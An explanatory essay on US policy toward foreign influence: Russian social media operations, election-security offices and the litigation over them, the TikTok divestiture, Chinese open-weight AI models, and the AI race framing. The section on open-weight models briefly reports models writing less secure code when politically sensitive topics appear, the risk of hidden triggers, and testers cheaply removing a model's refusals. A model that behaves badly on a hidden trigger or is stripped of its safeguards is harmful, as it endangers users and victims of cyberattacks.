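The Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company owned by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, paid people to post online under false identities. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* concluded that the agency worked at the Kremlin's direction to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton, and more broadly to set Americans against one another.

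The agency's planning began by 2014, when it sent two employees to the United States to gather intelligence. Its staff then posed as Americans, attracting followers with appeals to a group's pride or loyalties before posting material meant to anger them. Race was their main subject. "Blacktivist," a page for Black Americans, drew about 11 million likes, comments and shares, and "Stop A.I.," short for "Stop All Invaders," drew more than 12 million.

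In May 2016 the agency used one of its pages, "Heart of Texas," to call a protest against Islam outside an Islamic center in Houston. It used another, "United Muslims of America," to call a rally in defense of Islam at the same place and time. The agency spent $200 advertising the two events, and people came to both and shouted at each other.

Advertisements like these were a small part of the campaign, although early press coverage concentrated on them. The agency spent about $100,000 on ads over two years, while its operating costs were around $1.25 million a month. It relied mostly on free posts, including about 61,500 on Facebook, 116,000 on Instagram and 10.4 million on Twitter. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans encountered the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017.

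These totals make the agency's campaign to influence the election look larger than it was. More than half of its Twitter posts were in Russian, and someone who scrolled past a single post in two years could count toward the 126 million. Only about 5 percent of the ads that people saw before the election mentioned Clinton or Trump. The agency also became more active after the vote, more than tripling its activity on Instagram.

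Russia's military intelligence service separately stole documents and leaked them through invented personas. The platforms' fear of a second such leak later shaped their response to the Hunter Biden laptop story.

Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, published these findings together in October 2019 (*Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media*, 2019). The committee wanted companies and agencies to share more information, and online political ads to name their sponsors, as television ads must. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, added that Congress should pass a strong privacy law, because a foreign government can buy or steal Americans' personal data and use it to target them. Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and Jack Dorsey of Twitter had both agreed when he asked them that protecting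 privacy should be a national security priority.

Congress passed neither a general privacy law nor the proposed rule on online ads, so the response was mainly new government offices and voluntary cooperation.

### The institutions built in response

The government had been poorly prepared in 2016. That October the FBI hired a contractor to study a network of 13 pro-Russian Twitter accounts, but apparently nobody told Twitter about the results before the election. The Senate Intelligence Committee called the outsourcing "troubling."

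In 2017 the FBI created a Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated covert foreign campaigns and gave companies information about the accounts behind them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018, helped state and local officials protect voting systems. The State Department's Global Engagement Center was founded in 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda, and Congress widened its job to include propaganda by foreign states.

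In 2020, researchers at Stanford University, the University of Washington, the Atlantic Council and the analytics company Graphika formed the Election Integrity Partnership, a private project to track false claims about voting. They reported some of these claims to social media platforms, which decided what to do about them.

Much of this work soon involved posts by Americans. In 2020 state and local officials told CISA about false claims, such as a wrong election date, and CISA forwarded the reports to the platforms. In 2021 CISA replaced its foreign influence task force with a team that dealt with false information from any source.

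### The effect on voters

The best evidence suggests that the Russian posts had little effect on votes, at least on Twitter. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users whom a polling company surveyed in April and October 2016 and contacted again after the election. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's own list to identify those from Russian accounts. They compared each person's views and voting preferences before and after the campaign.

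One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts. Self-described strong Republicans, most of whom probably already favored Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians.

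Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and changes in people's opinions, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Their central estimate was that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is close to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so if the posts affected nobody else, even a 0.78-point rise among users would have moved the total vote by less than 0.2 points.

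The study's researchers could see which posts appeared in people's feeds but not which ones they read, and they could not assign exposure at random. They did not study Facebook, Instagram or the leaked documents. The result also may not hold for newer methods. Moody, Masnick and Cushing, in *persuasion*, describe experiments in 2026 with 6,923 people, in which AI systems changed minds in conversation more reliably than professional canvassers and champion debaters did.

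Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have done the most damage by making Americans believe it had worked, and so giving them a reason to doubt the election. If so, alarm about interference can help the foreign government, so officials who warn the public have to avoid exaggerating.

### From the laptop story to the House investigation

In October 2020, three weeks before the election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. Twitter blocked links to the article under its rule against hacked material, and Facebook limited the article's spread. The FBI had warned the companies that year to expect another foreign "hack and leak" operation. Days later, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the story looked like Russian work, though they acknowledged they had no evidence of Russian involvement.

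No evidence emerged that Russia was behind the release of Hunter Biden's emails, and newspapers later authenticated thousands of them. Twitter had blocked links to the New York Post's article about the emails. It allowed them again after about two days, and Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, admitted that the block had been a mistake. Many Republicans concluded that social media companies and former intelligence officials had used the Russian threat to protect Joe Biden.

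In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work on false information. The department said the board would have no power over what Americans posted, but it explained the board's job badly, and critics compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it in August.

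Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and gave journalists access to its internal documents. Their articles, known as the Twitter Files, showed that FBI employees had regularly sent the company lists of accounts to check against its rules. Matt Taibbi, who wrote the first installment, said he had seen no evidence that the government was involved in the laptop decision. Later installments put more weight on the FBI's earlier warnings.

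When Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, they created a Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, led by Representative Jim Jordan, which investigated the agencies' contacts with the platforms. Jordan also demanded documents from the universities in the Election Integrity Partnership and accused the researchers of helping the government censor Americans indirectly. Stanford cut back its part of the work in 2024, after spending heavily on legal fees because of the investigation and several lawsuits.

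### *Murthy v. Missouri*

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration in 2022, arguing that officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty barred many agencies from a wide range of contacts with the companies. He wrote that the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history," as quoted in Masnick's *murthy v. missouri*, which is hostile to the ruling. An appeals court narrowed the order, telling officials not to "coerce or significantly encourage" the removal of lawful speech.

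In *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024), the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6 to 3 without deciding whether officials had violated the First Amendment. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, which requires showing an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them in response to an official they had sued.

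The plaintiffs' claims failed for several reasons. The platforms had their own motives for removing posts and had begun restricting some of the plaintiffs before the contacts with officials started. By 2022 those contacts had become much less frequent. One plaintiff, Jim Hoft, blamed the FBI for Twitter's rules on hacked material, but Twitter had restricted him under a different rule, on intimate images. The justices did accept that the government "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices."

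The vote did not follow party lines exactly. AEI's *Reflections on Murthy v. Missouri* pointed out that three of the six justices in the majority were Republican nominees. The three dissenters were also Republican nominees, and Alito (2024) wrote for them that officials had coerced the platforms. He focused on the White House and the Surgeon General's office, which had pressed Facebook about COVID-19. His argument for coercion therefore did not depend on the election security work of CISA or the FBI.

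People on both sides overstated the decision. Fitzhenry and von Spakovsky (2024), in *Americans’ Right to Speak Suffers a Body Blow From Supreme Court*, treated the government's "coordinated censorship" as an established fact, though the Court had not held that it occurred. Free Press said in the headline of *Supreme Court Ruling on Social Media Affirms the First Amendment* (2024) that the ruling also affirmed the government's responsibility to protect the public from misinformation, which the Court had not held either.

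### The closures of 2025 and the visa bans

Trump signed an order against "federal censorship" on his first day back in office. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, citing other priorities and the risk of "weaponization." CISA placed on leave employees who had worked to counter false information about elections. It also stopped funding a center that election officials used to share warnings about cyberattacks, although that work had little to do with social media posts.

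Congress let the Global Engagement Center's legal authority expire in December 2024. In April 2025 Marco Rubio, the new secretary of state, closed the office that had replaced the center, saying that it had silenced Americans. The Senate committee had found that the Internet Research Agency attacked Rubio during the 2016 primaries, when he was running for president.

In May 2025 Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who were "complicit in censoring Americans." That December the State Department barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the European Union's law on online platforms. The others ran organizations that campaign against hate speech and disinformation, including the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers. Conservatives say its ratings cost right-wing sites advertising revenue, according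 to a Fox News report reproduced in The Right Scoop's *Judge Boasberg BLOCKS Trump visa policy* (2026).

The restrictions could also apply to people who had never dealt with American political speech. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) objected that the restrictions could keep out someone who worked in Europe to stop the spread of child sexual abuse material.

On July 14, 2026, Judge James Boasberg blocked the policy in a case brought by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group whose members include foreign researchers living in the United States. Raymond (2026), in *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*, reported that Boasberg found the policy likely to violate the First Amendment. Boasberg wrote that the researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work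 in content moderation," even if they had no connection to a foreign government's censorship. The ruling was temporary, and the administration could appeal.

The administration's case for the visa bans resembles a claim of foreign interference, with European regulators in place of Russian agents. Rubio accused foreign officials of "flagrant censorship actions against U.S. tech companies" and American citizens. But the response to Russia involved asking American platforms to police their users more closely, whereas the visa bans discourage such requests.

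### The critics' case and the researchers' reply

Critics of the government's work with the platforms argue that officials' requests usually carry pressure even without an explicit threat, because the companies depend on the government for favorable laws and fear antitrust suits. Users may never learn that an official was involved. National Review's *Supreme Court Turns a Blind Eye to Federal Authorities Pressuring Social-Media Companies* (2024) argued that *Murthy* makes this hidden pressure much harder to challenge, because victims must prove what caused the removal of their posts. Critics also cite the laptop story as proof that experts can mistake true and politically important information for foreign propaganda.

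Researchers reply that they had no power to remove anything. The Election Integrity Partnership's final report found that platforms labeled, removed or otherwise restricted about 35 percent of the links it sent them, so the companies usually declined to act. The researchers also consider their work free speech. Carrie DeCell, a lawyer for the coalition in the visa case, said the policy punished researchers for work that the public needs and the First Amendment protects, according to InternetUA's *У США суд заблокував візові обмеження адміністрації Трампа для дослідників дезінформації* (2026).

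Masnick reported in July 2026 that a lawsuit against disinformation researchers had been dismissed after they had spent years defending themselves. He argued that the suit had already succeeded as censorship.

The critics are right that secret requests from officials are dangerous. Platforms often refused, but the requests they granted could still have been coercive. This is a reason to publish the requests, or to forbid threats as the Supreme Court did in an unrelated case a month before *Murthy*, but not to close an office that investigates Russian agents. The critics also have much stronger evidence against the White House's demands about COVID-19 than against the researchers.

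### How a foreign threat became a partisan dispute

The Russian campaign was hard to counter without affecting Americans because its accounts looked American and Americans spread their posts. Sean Hannity, a conservative television host, and Michael McFaul, Barack Obama's former ambassador to Russia, both unknowingly shared them. Eady and colleagues found that by election day in 2016, 75 to 80 percent of the exposure to foreign influence accounts came through retweets. A platform that deleted the original posts or restricted their spread therefore also interfered with what its American users had chosen to share.

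Rules against fake accounts or false claims apply to Americans as well as foreigners. Sandberg told the Senate in 2018 that Facebook removed both foreign and domestic inauthentic activity, and that "a lot more of the activity is domestic." In 2020 the most prominent false claims about the election came from Trump and his supporters. Enforcement against these claims therefore affected mainly Republicans, whose leaders had good reason to see the rules as an attack. They then blamed the whole election security effort, including the parts that dealt only with foreign states.

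The response to Russian interference was only one cause of the partisan split. Trump rejected the findings about Russia from the beginning, before CISA existed, because they cast doubt on his victory. But Burr's committee still produced a bipartisan report in 2019, so Republican officials had not yet abandoned the issue. Later disputes over Hunter Biden's laptop, the 2020 results and COVID-19 gave them a reason to treat the response as worse than the threat.

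### Whether AI rules could follow the same course

Rules about what AI models may tell users, or about bias in their decisions, have already begun to divide the parties in this way. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told a federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump objected that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. His administration has also required the models that federal agencies buy to be free of "ideological" bias. Democrats could call that censorship, since officials would have to decide which answers are neutral.

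Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network are less likely to cause this kind of dispute. Officials who run them don't have to judge political claims, and the results do not favor one party's voters. The main danger would come from having the same agency also judge political claims. Both parties supported CISA's help with voting systems, but the agency also forwarded complaints about Americans' posts, and in 2025 it lost staff and funding for both kinds of work.

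## TikTok and the treatment of a foreign product as the threat

TikTok is a short-video app with about 170 million American users. ByteDance, a Beijing-based company, owned it until January 2026. In 2024, Congress voted to ban the app unless ByteDance sold it, reasoning that the Chinese government could control the company.

### The data and the algorithm

Supporters of the ban said that ByteDance could give Americans' personal data to the Chinese government, and that the government could make ByteDance alter the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses each user's next video, to spread or bury political messages. The two dangers need different remedies, because storing the data in Texas does not stop an engineer in Beijing from changing the feed.

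The evidence about data is stronger. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. In 2022 BuzzFeed News reported that ByteDance employees in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. They mostly did so while working on Project Texas, TikTok's plan to cut off that access, according to the website techyes. That December ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up journalists' data to find out who was leaking to them.

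Former employees told Fortune (2024) that Project Texas staff had to record decisions in a messaging system that ByteDance controlled in China, because colleagues elsewhere could not use the American version. TikTok said the article relied on outdated information and fabrications. Three months later the Justice Department described the same messaging system, Lark, in a court filing. According to Tucker (2024), the department also alleged that TikTok could collect information in bulk on users based on their views on gun control, abortion and religion.

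All of this concerns access by the company. No public evidence shows that the Chinese government obtained Americans' data from TikTok.

The evidence about the algorithm is weaker. In 2019 the *Guardian* published moderation rules that required staff to remove or limit videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. ByteDance said it had already withdrawn the rules. In 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American research group, found that hashtags on subjects sensitive to Beijing were much rarer on TikTok than on Instagram. But Instagram is older and has different users, so it would have more posts about some of these subjects even without interference. In court, the government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw.

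If legislators wait for proof of misuse, they might not get it until an election or a war. But an argument based only on what a rival could do gives them little help in judging how likely the harm is, or how much speech they should restrict to prevent it.

### The 2020 orders and the 2024 law

Trump first tried to act alone, ordering a ban on transactions with ByteDance on August 6, 2020 under a law that gives presidents power over foreign commerce in an emergency. Eight days later he ordered the company to sell TikTok's American business. Federal judges blocked the ban that autumn because the emergency law does not let presidents restrict personal communications or "informational materials," which probably included TikTok's videos. Biden revoked the ban in 2021 but kept negotiating with ByteDance over security.

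Congress could write a law without those exceptions. It began in December 2022 by banning TikTok from federal employees' work devices. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 for the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which forbade app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The House passed a revised version 360 to 58 in April as part of a larger security bill. The Senate then voted 79 to 18 for a package that also contained military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The March vote is the best measure of support for the TikTok provisions alone, because some senators may have accepted them to get the aid passed.

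To qualify as a sale under the law, a deal has to end the foreign adversary's control of the app. It must also end any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owner, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm. The president decides whether a deal meets these conditions.

### *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court rejected their challenge in December 2024, accepting the dangers to data and of covert manipulation as reasons for the law, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland* explains. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, but on narrower grounds.

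The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech enough for the First Amendment to apply. Preventing China from collecting data on 170 million people has nothing to do with what those people post, so the justices used intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Under this test, the government must show an important interest, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary. The justices found that the law passed because of the government's interest in preventing the data collection.

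The justices concluded that Congress would have passed the law over the data concerns alone, and they did not endorse its second aim, preventing manipulation of the feed. Choosing which videos to promote is similar to editing, and a government that punishes a company for such choices is regulating content. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch praised his colleagues for leaving the manipulation argument aside, according to The Daily Signal. He saw that argument as close to the kind of censorship he had criticized in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the case about officials' pressure on platforms.

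TikTok also objected that other companies collect similar data. The Court answered that the government may address one part of a problem at a time, and that TikTok's "scale and susceptibility to foreign adversary control" justified treating it differently, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025) reported. The First Amendment therefore did not require Congress to protect Americans' data from other companies as well.

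### A year without enforcement

The ban took effect on January 19, 2025. TikTok went offline for several hours and came back when President-elect Trump promised not to enforce the law. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. Trump issued five orders that year, one each in January, April and June and two in September, that postponed enforcement until January 2026.

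App stores and hosting companies risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, according to Savage, or as much as $850 billion for 170 million users. To reassure them, the Justice Department told Apple in a letter that the company had broken no law and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. The department also sent letters to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, objected that the letters rested on a radical theory of presidential power, under which a president can set aside Congress's decisions on foreign affairs whenever they are inconvenient.

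The delays also weaken the case that TikTok was an urgent danger. Trump had called the app a threat in 2020, and large majorities of both parties in Congress had agreed, yet the government let ByteDance keep it for another year. Few members of Congress seriously tried to stop Trump's delays.

### Who controls the app now

ByteDance transferred the American app to a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15 percent. ByteDance owns 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit, and affiliates of its existing investors own another 30.1 percent, as Fortune (2025) reported. Americans hold a majority of the seven board seats.

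The joint venture controls American users' data, which it keeps in Oracle's cloud, but it shares control of the algorithm with ByteDance. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*, ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses it to the joint venture, which reviews the code, retrains the algorithm on American data and sets the rules for removing posts. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* warns that Oracle can audit what the algorithm does but cannot by itself change how it works or block updates based on ByteDance's intellectual property.

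Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who opposed the 2024 law but considers the security risk real, wrote to the joint venture that the license was exactly the kind of continuing relationship Congress had tried to prohibit. He doubted that reviewing the code would help much. The Justice Department had told the appeals court in 2024 that TikTok's software had about two billion lines of code, that Oracle expected a review to take three years, and that reviewers could not reliably tell a commercial feature from a malicious one. ByteDance could also label a harmful change as an urgent security fix, forcing the joint venture to choose between installing it unchecked and leaving users exposed. Markey asked for a copy of the license and a timetable for the retraining, neither of which the joint venture had published.

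The administration considers the matter settled. In July, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) advised that federal employees could use the app at work again. The 2022 law covers apps from any company "owned by" ByteDance, and the office read "owned" to mean controlled, reasoning that people don't usually say a minority shareholder owns a company. To support this reading, it added that the joint venture operated independently, relying on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. The opinion does not discuss the license. In August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) lifted the ban on government devices.

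Fortune (2026) observed that the result looks much like Project Texas, a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. That plan also relied on Oracle's servers and code review, and the Biden administration had judged it inadequate. The main addition is a change of ownership. This gives Americans more power over the data, which was the better-supported concern, but only partly addresses the concern about the algorithm.

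### What the law left alone

The 2024 law does not regulate how social media services are designed. A feed that keeps a 13-year-old awake until two in the morning is legal under it, as long as the owner is not from an adversary country. The sale did not require TikTok to collect less data or change its feed for children, and Facebook, Instagram and YouTube did not have to change anything.

*In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws* (McBrien, 2025), written for the privacy group EPIC, argued that TikTok was far from the only company abusing Americans' personal data. Congress did pass one broader rule in the same package as the TikTok law, barring data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, from selling sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rule applies to American brokers, but it restricts who may receive the data and leaves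 platforms free to collect it.

Three months after the TikTok law passed, the Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act by a larger margin, but the House never voted on it. The contrast suggests that many legislators found it easier to act against one Chinese owner than to impose duties on American companies. Broader regulation had been failing for years and had its own opponents, so the TikTok law did not necessarily take its place.

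Meta had a commercial interest in this outcome, since TikTok was its most successful new competitor. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that Zuckerberg had told Trump at a private dinner the previous autumn that Chinese internet companies were a bigger concern than reining in Facebook. Facebook said Zuckerberg did not recall discussing TikTok at the dinner.

In March 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Meta was paying Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to turn the public against TikTok. The firm placed opinion articles and letters in local newspapers without disclosing Meta's role. It also promoted stories about dangerous "TikTok trends," some of which had apparently started on Facebook. One of its directors wrote in an internal email that the campaign should present Meta as the current punching bag but TikTok as "the real threat." Another email suggested adding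 that state attorneys general and members of Congress should not focus on the bills then under consideration.

Meta's spokesman replied that every platform, including TikTok, should face scrutiny in keeping with its success. The emails suggest that the campaign instead aimed to use TikTok's foreign ownership to draw attention away from rules for Meta. They do not show that the campaign worked. Intelligence officials had their own reasons to worry about TikTok, and Congress voted two years later. Unlike Facebook's earlier national-champion argument, the campaign was meant to get lawmakers to act against a competitor.

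### Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, presented Chinese open-weight AI models as a threat in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model processes information, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own computers.

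The chairmen compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the report's three main examples. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. The delivery company DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. The coding company Anysphere built its main model on one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and this became public only after an outside developer noticed.

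Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, listed the chairmen's main proposals: barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a record of which models a product contains, and building American open-weight models. As with TikTok, the restrictions would depend on the maker's nationality, so an American model with the same flaws could remain in use.

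The closest parallel to TikTok is a chatbot that a Chinese company runs itself. In April 2025, Moolenaar's committee called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel" for gathering intelligence on Americans, as CyberScoop reported. The company receives the questions people type into the app and can change the model's answers at any time.

A downloaded model can run without its maker. Airbnb keeps its copies on servers in the United States, and the chairmen accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba cannot alter those copies or switch them off. As evidence of four developers' links to the army, the chairmen also cited a Chinese military project that called for the developers' models to run on a network cut off from the internet. The project also illustrates how little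 a downloaded model depends on its maker.

The concern about data, which persuaded the Supreme Court in TikTok's case, therefore mostly disappears when a company runs a downloaded model itself. The concern about manipulation remains in a different form. A developer can train a model to avoid certain subjects or to behave badly under particular conditions, and the downloaded copy will behave the same way. The report cites research finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A user can test a downloaded model for as long as necessary without the developer changing it, but ordinary tests can miss a rare trigger.

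A forced sale would be useless for Chinese open-weight models, because a new American owner could not recall the copies already downloaded. A ban would be hard to enforce, since companies can rename a model and build it into other products. It would also hurt American businesses more than losing TikTok would have hurt advertisers, who could move to Instagram or YouTube. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a comparison that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

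The comparison with Huawei exaggerates how hard it is to switch models, which doesn't require physical work on cell towers. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately. Companies could become more dependent if they come to need new versions and Chinese developers charge more for them or withhold them, though the copies they already have will keep working.

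Some of the dangers the report describes have little to do with who made the model. One example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattack tools. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The chairmen also cite break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker used a DeepSeek model. Barring American companies from using Chinese models would not stop an attacker from downloading one. A rule against releasing models whose safeguards are this easy to remove would have to cover American developers too, including those the chairmen want to build an alternative to Chinese models.

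## How frontier AI came to be described as a race with China

American officials and companies began to describe AI as a race with China in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They have never agreed on what winning means. Some think that to win, the United States must be the first to build a decisive technology, while others think it must get the rest of the world to use American products. Officials have therefore cited the race both as a reason to stop selling AI chips to China and as a reason to sell them.

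### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Such plans are common, and the Obama White House had issued one for AI research nine months earlier. But American defense and technology circles took the Chinese plan as a challenge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, cites a sponsored magazine article in which the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the contest at least as consequential as the space race.

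In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission warned in its 2021 final report that unless the United States acted, it would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*). The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten export controls on chip-making equipment.

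The Biden administration took up the second idea. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible." Schmidt had founded the project, a private organization, to continue the commission's work.

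Three weeks later the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China any chips above a set performance level or the machines for making advanced chips. Officials would normally refuse the applications. The rules also covered many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips.

The department said China could use the chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. ChatGPT came out the following month, so these reasons did not depend on chatbots or on a belief that AI would soon match human ability.

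### "Situational Awareness" and DeepSeek

That belief became more influential in Washington after ChatGPT. Several Biden officials began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to Transformer, they thought that it might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest public case for this view in "Situational Awareness," a long essay published in June 2024. He argued that AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Even a short lead at that point could give a country a decisive military advantage. He warned that China could still catch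 up by stealing the laboratories' secrets or by building power plants and data centers faster. He therefore wanted far stricter security, an enormous American construction program and, eventually, a government project to build superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the laboratories, so his claim of a race was not an argument for light regulation. He also had money at stake. Soon after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Transformer put its size at more than $1.5 billion.

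Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a related strategy in an essay that October. A group of democracies would use export controls to keep powerful AI from their rivals while quickly scaling up their own. They would then offer other countries a share of the economic benefits if those countries gave up competing with the democracies.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that depended on the buyer's country. It would also have controlled exports of some models' weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that American companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

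On January 20, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, only four months after OpenAI had released a preview of o1. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good models needed so many chips.

David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, cited R1 in defending the repeal of Biden's executive order. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." That was a strong claim, since the order mainly required companies to report to the government.

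R1 was also ambiguous evidence about whether export controls on chips worked. Opponents could say the controls had failed, but DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to fall just within the 2022 limits and that the Commerce Department restricted only in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

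### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its first sentence says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) notes that the plan presents this dominance as the foundation of national security. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* reports that the plan contains more than 90 federal actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

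At home, the plan proposes removing regulatory barriers, building data centers faster, discouraging strict state laws and getting federal agencies to buy more AI. It also calls for government testing of frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so even this plan does not treat every safety measure as a handicap. Abroad, it proposes exporting complete packages of American chips, models, software and standards to allies and enforcing the chip controls more strictly.

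The plan was released shortly before an AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended the conference and told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's first sentence. The participant said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government's AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, now describes a race for "global dominance in super intelligence." The reason given there is that whoever has "the largest SI ecosystem" will set global standards. Although the new name suggests the finish line in Aschenbrenner's race, a country could have the largest ecosystem without being the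 first to build superintelligence.

### Two ways to win

Aschenbrenner and some of Biden's officials believed that the country that first develops transformative AI wins for good. This first-to-build view is a form of the dominance doctrine. On this view, no profit from selling chips to China could justify the risk of helping it win.

In the adoption view, the winner is the country whose technology everyone else uses. David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." As with an operating system, if developers in Brazil or Indonesia learn to write software for Nvidia's chips, they will probably buy more of them, and American companies will earn the money to design the next generation. Every sale then strengthens the American position, perhaps even a sale to China. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips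 than for the United States to give China a reason to build its own.

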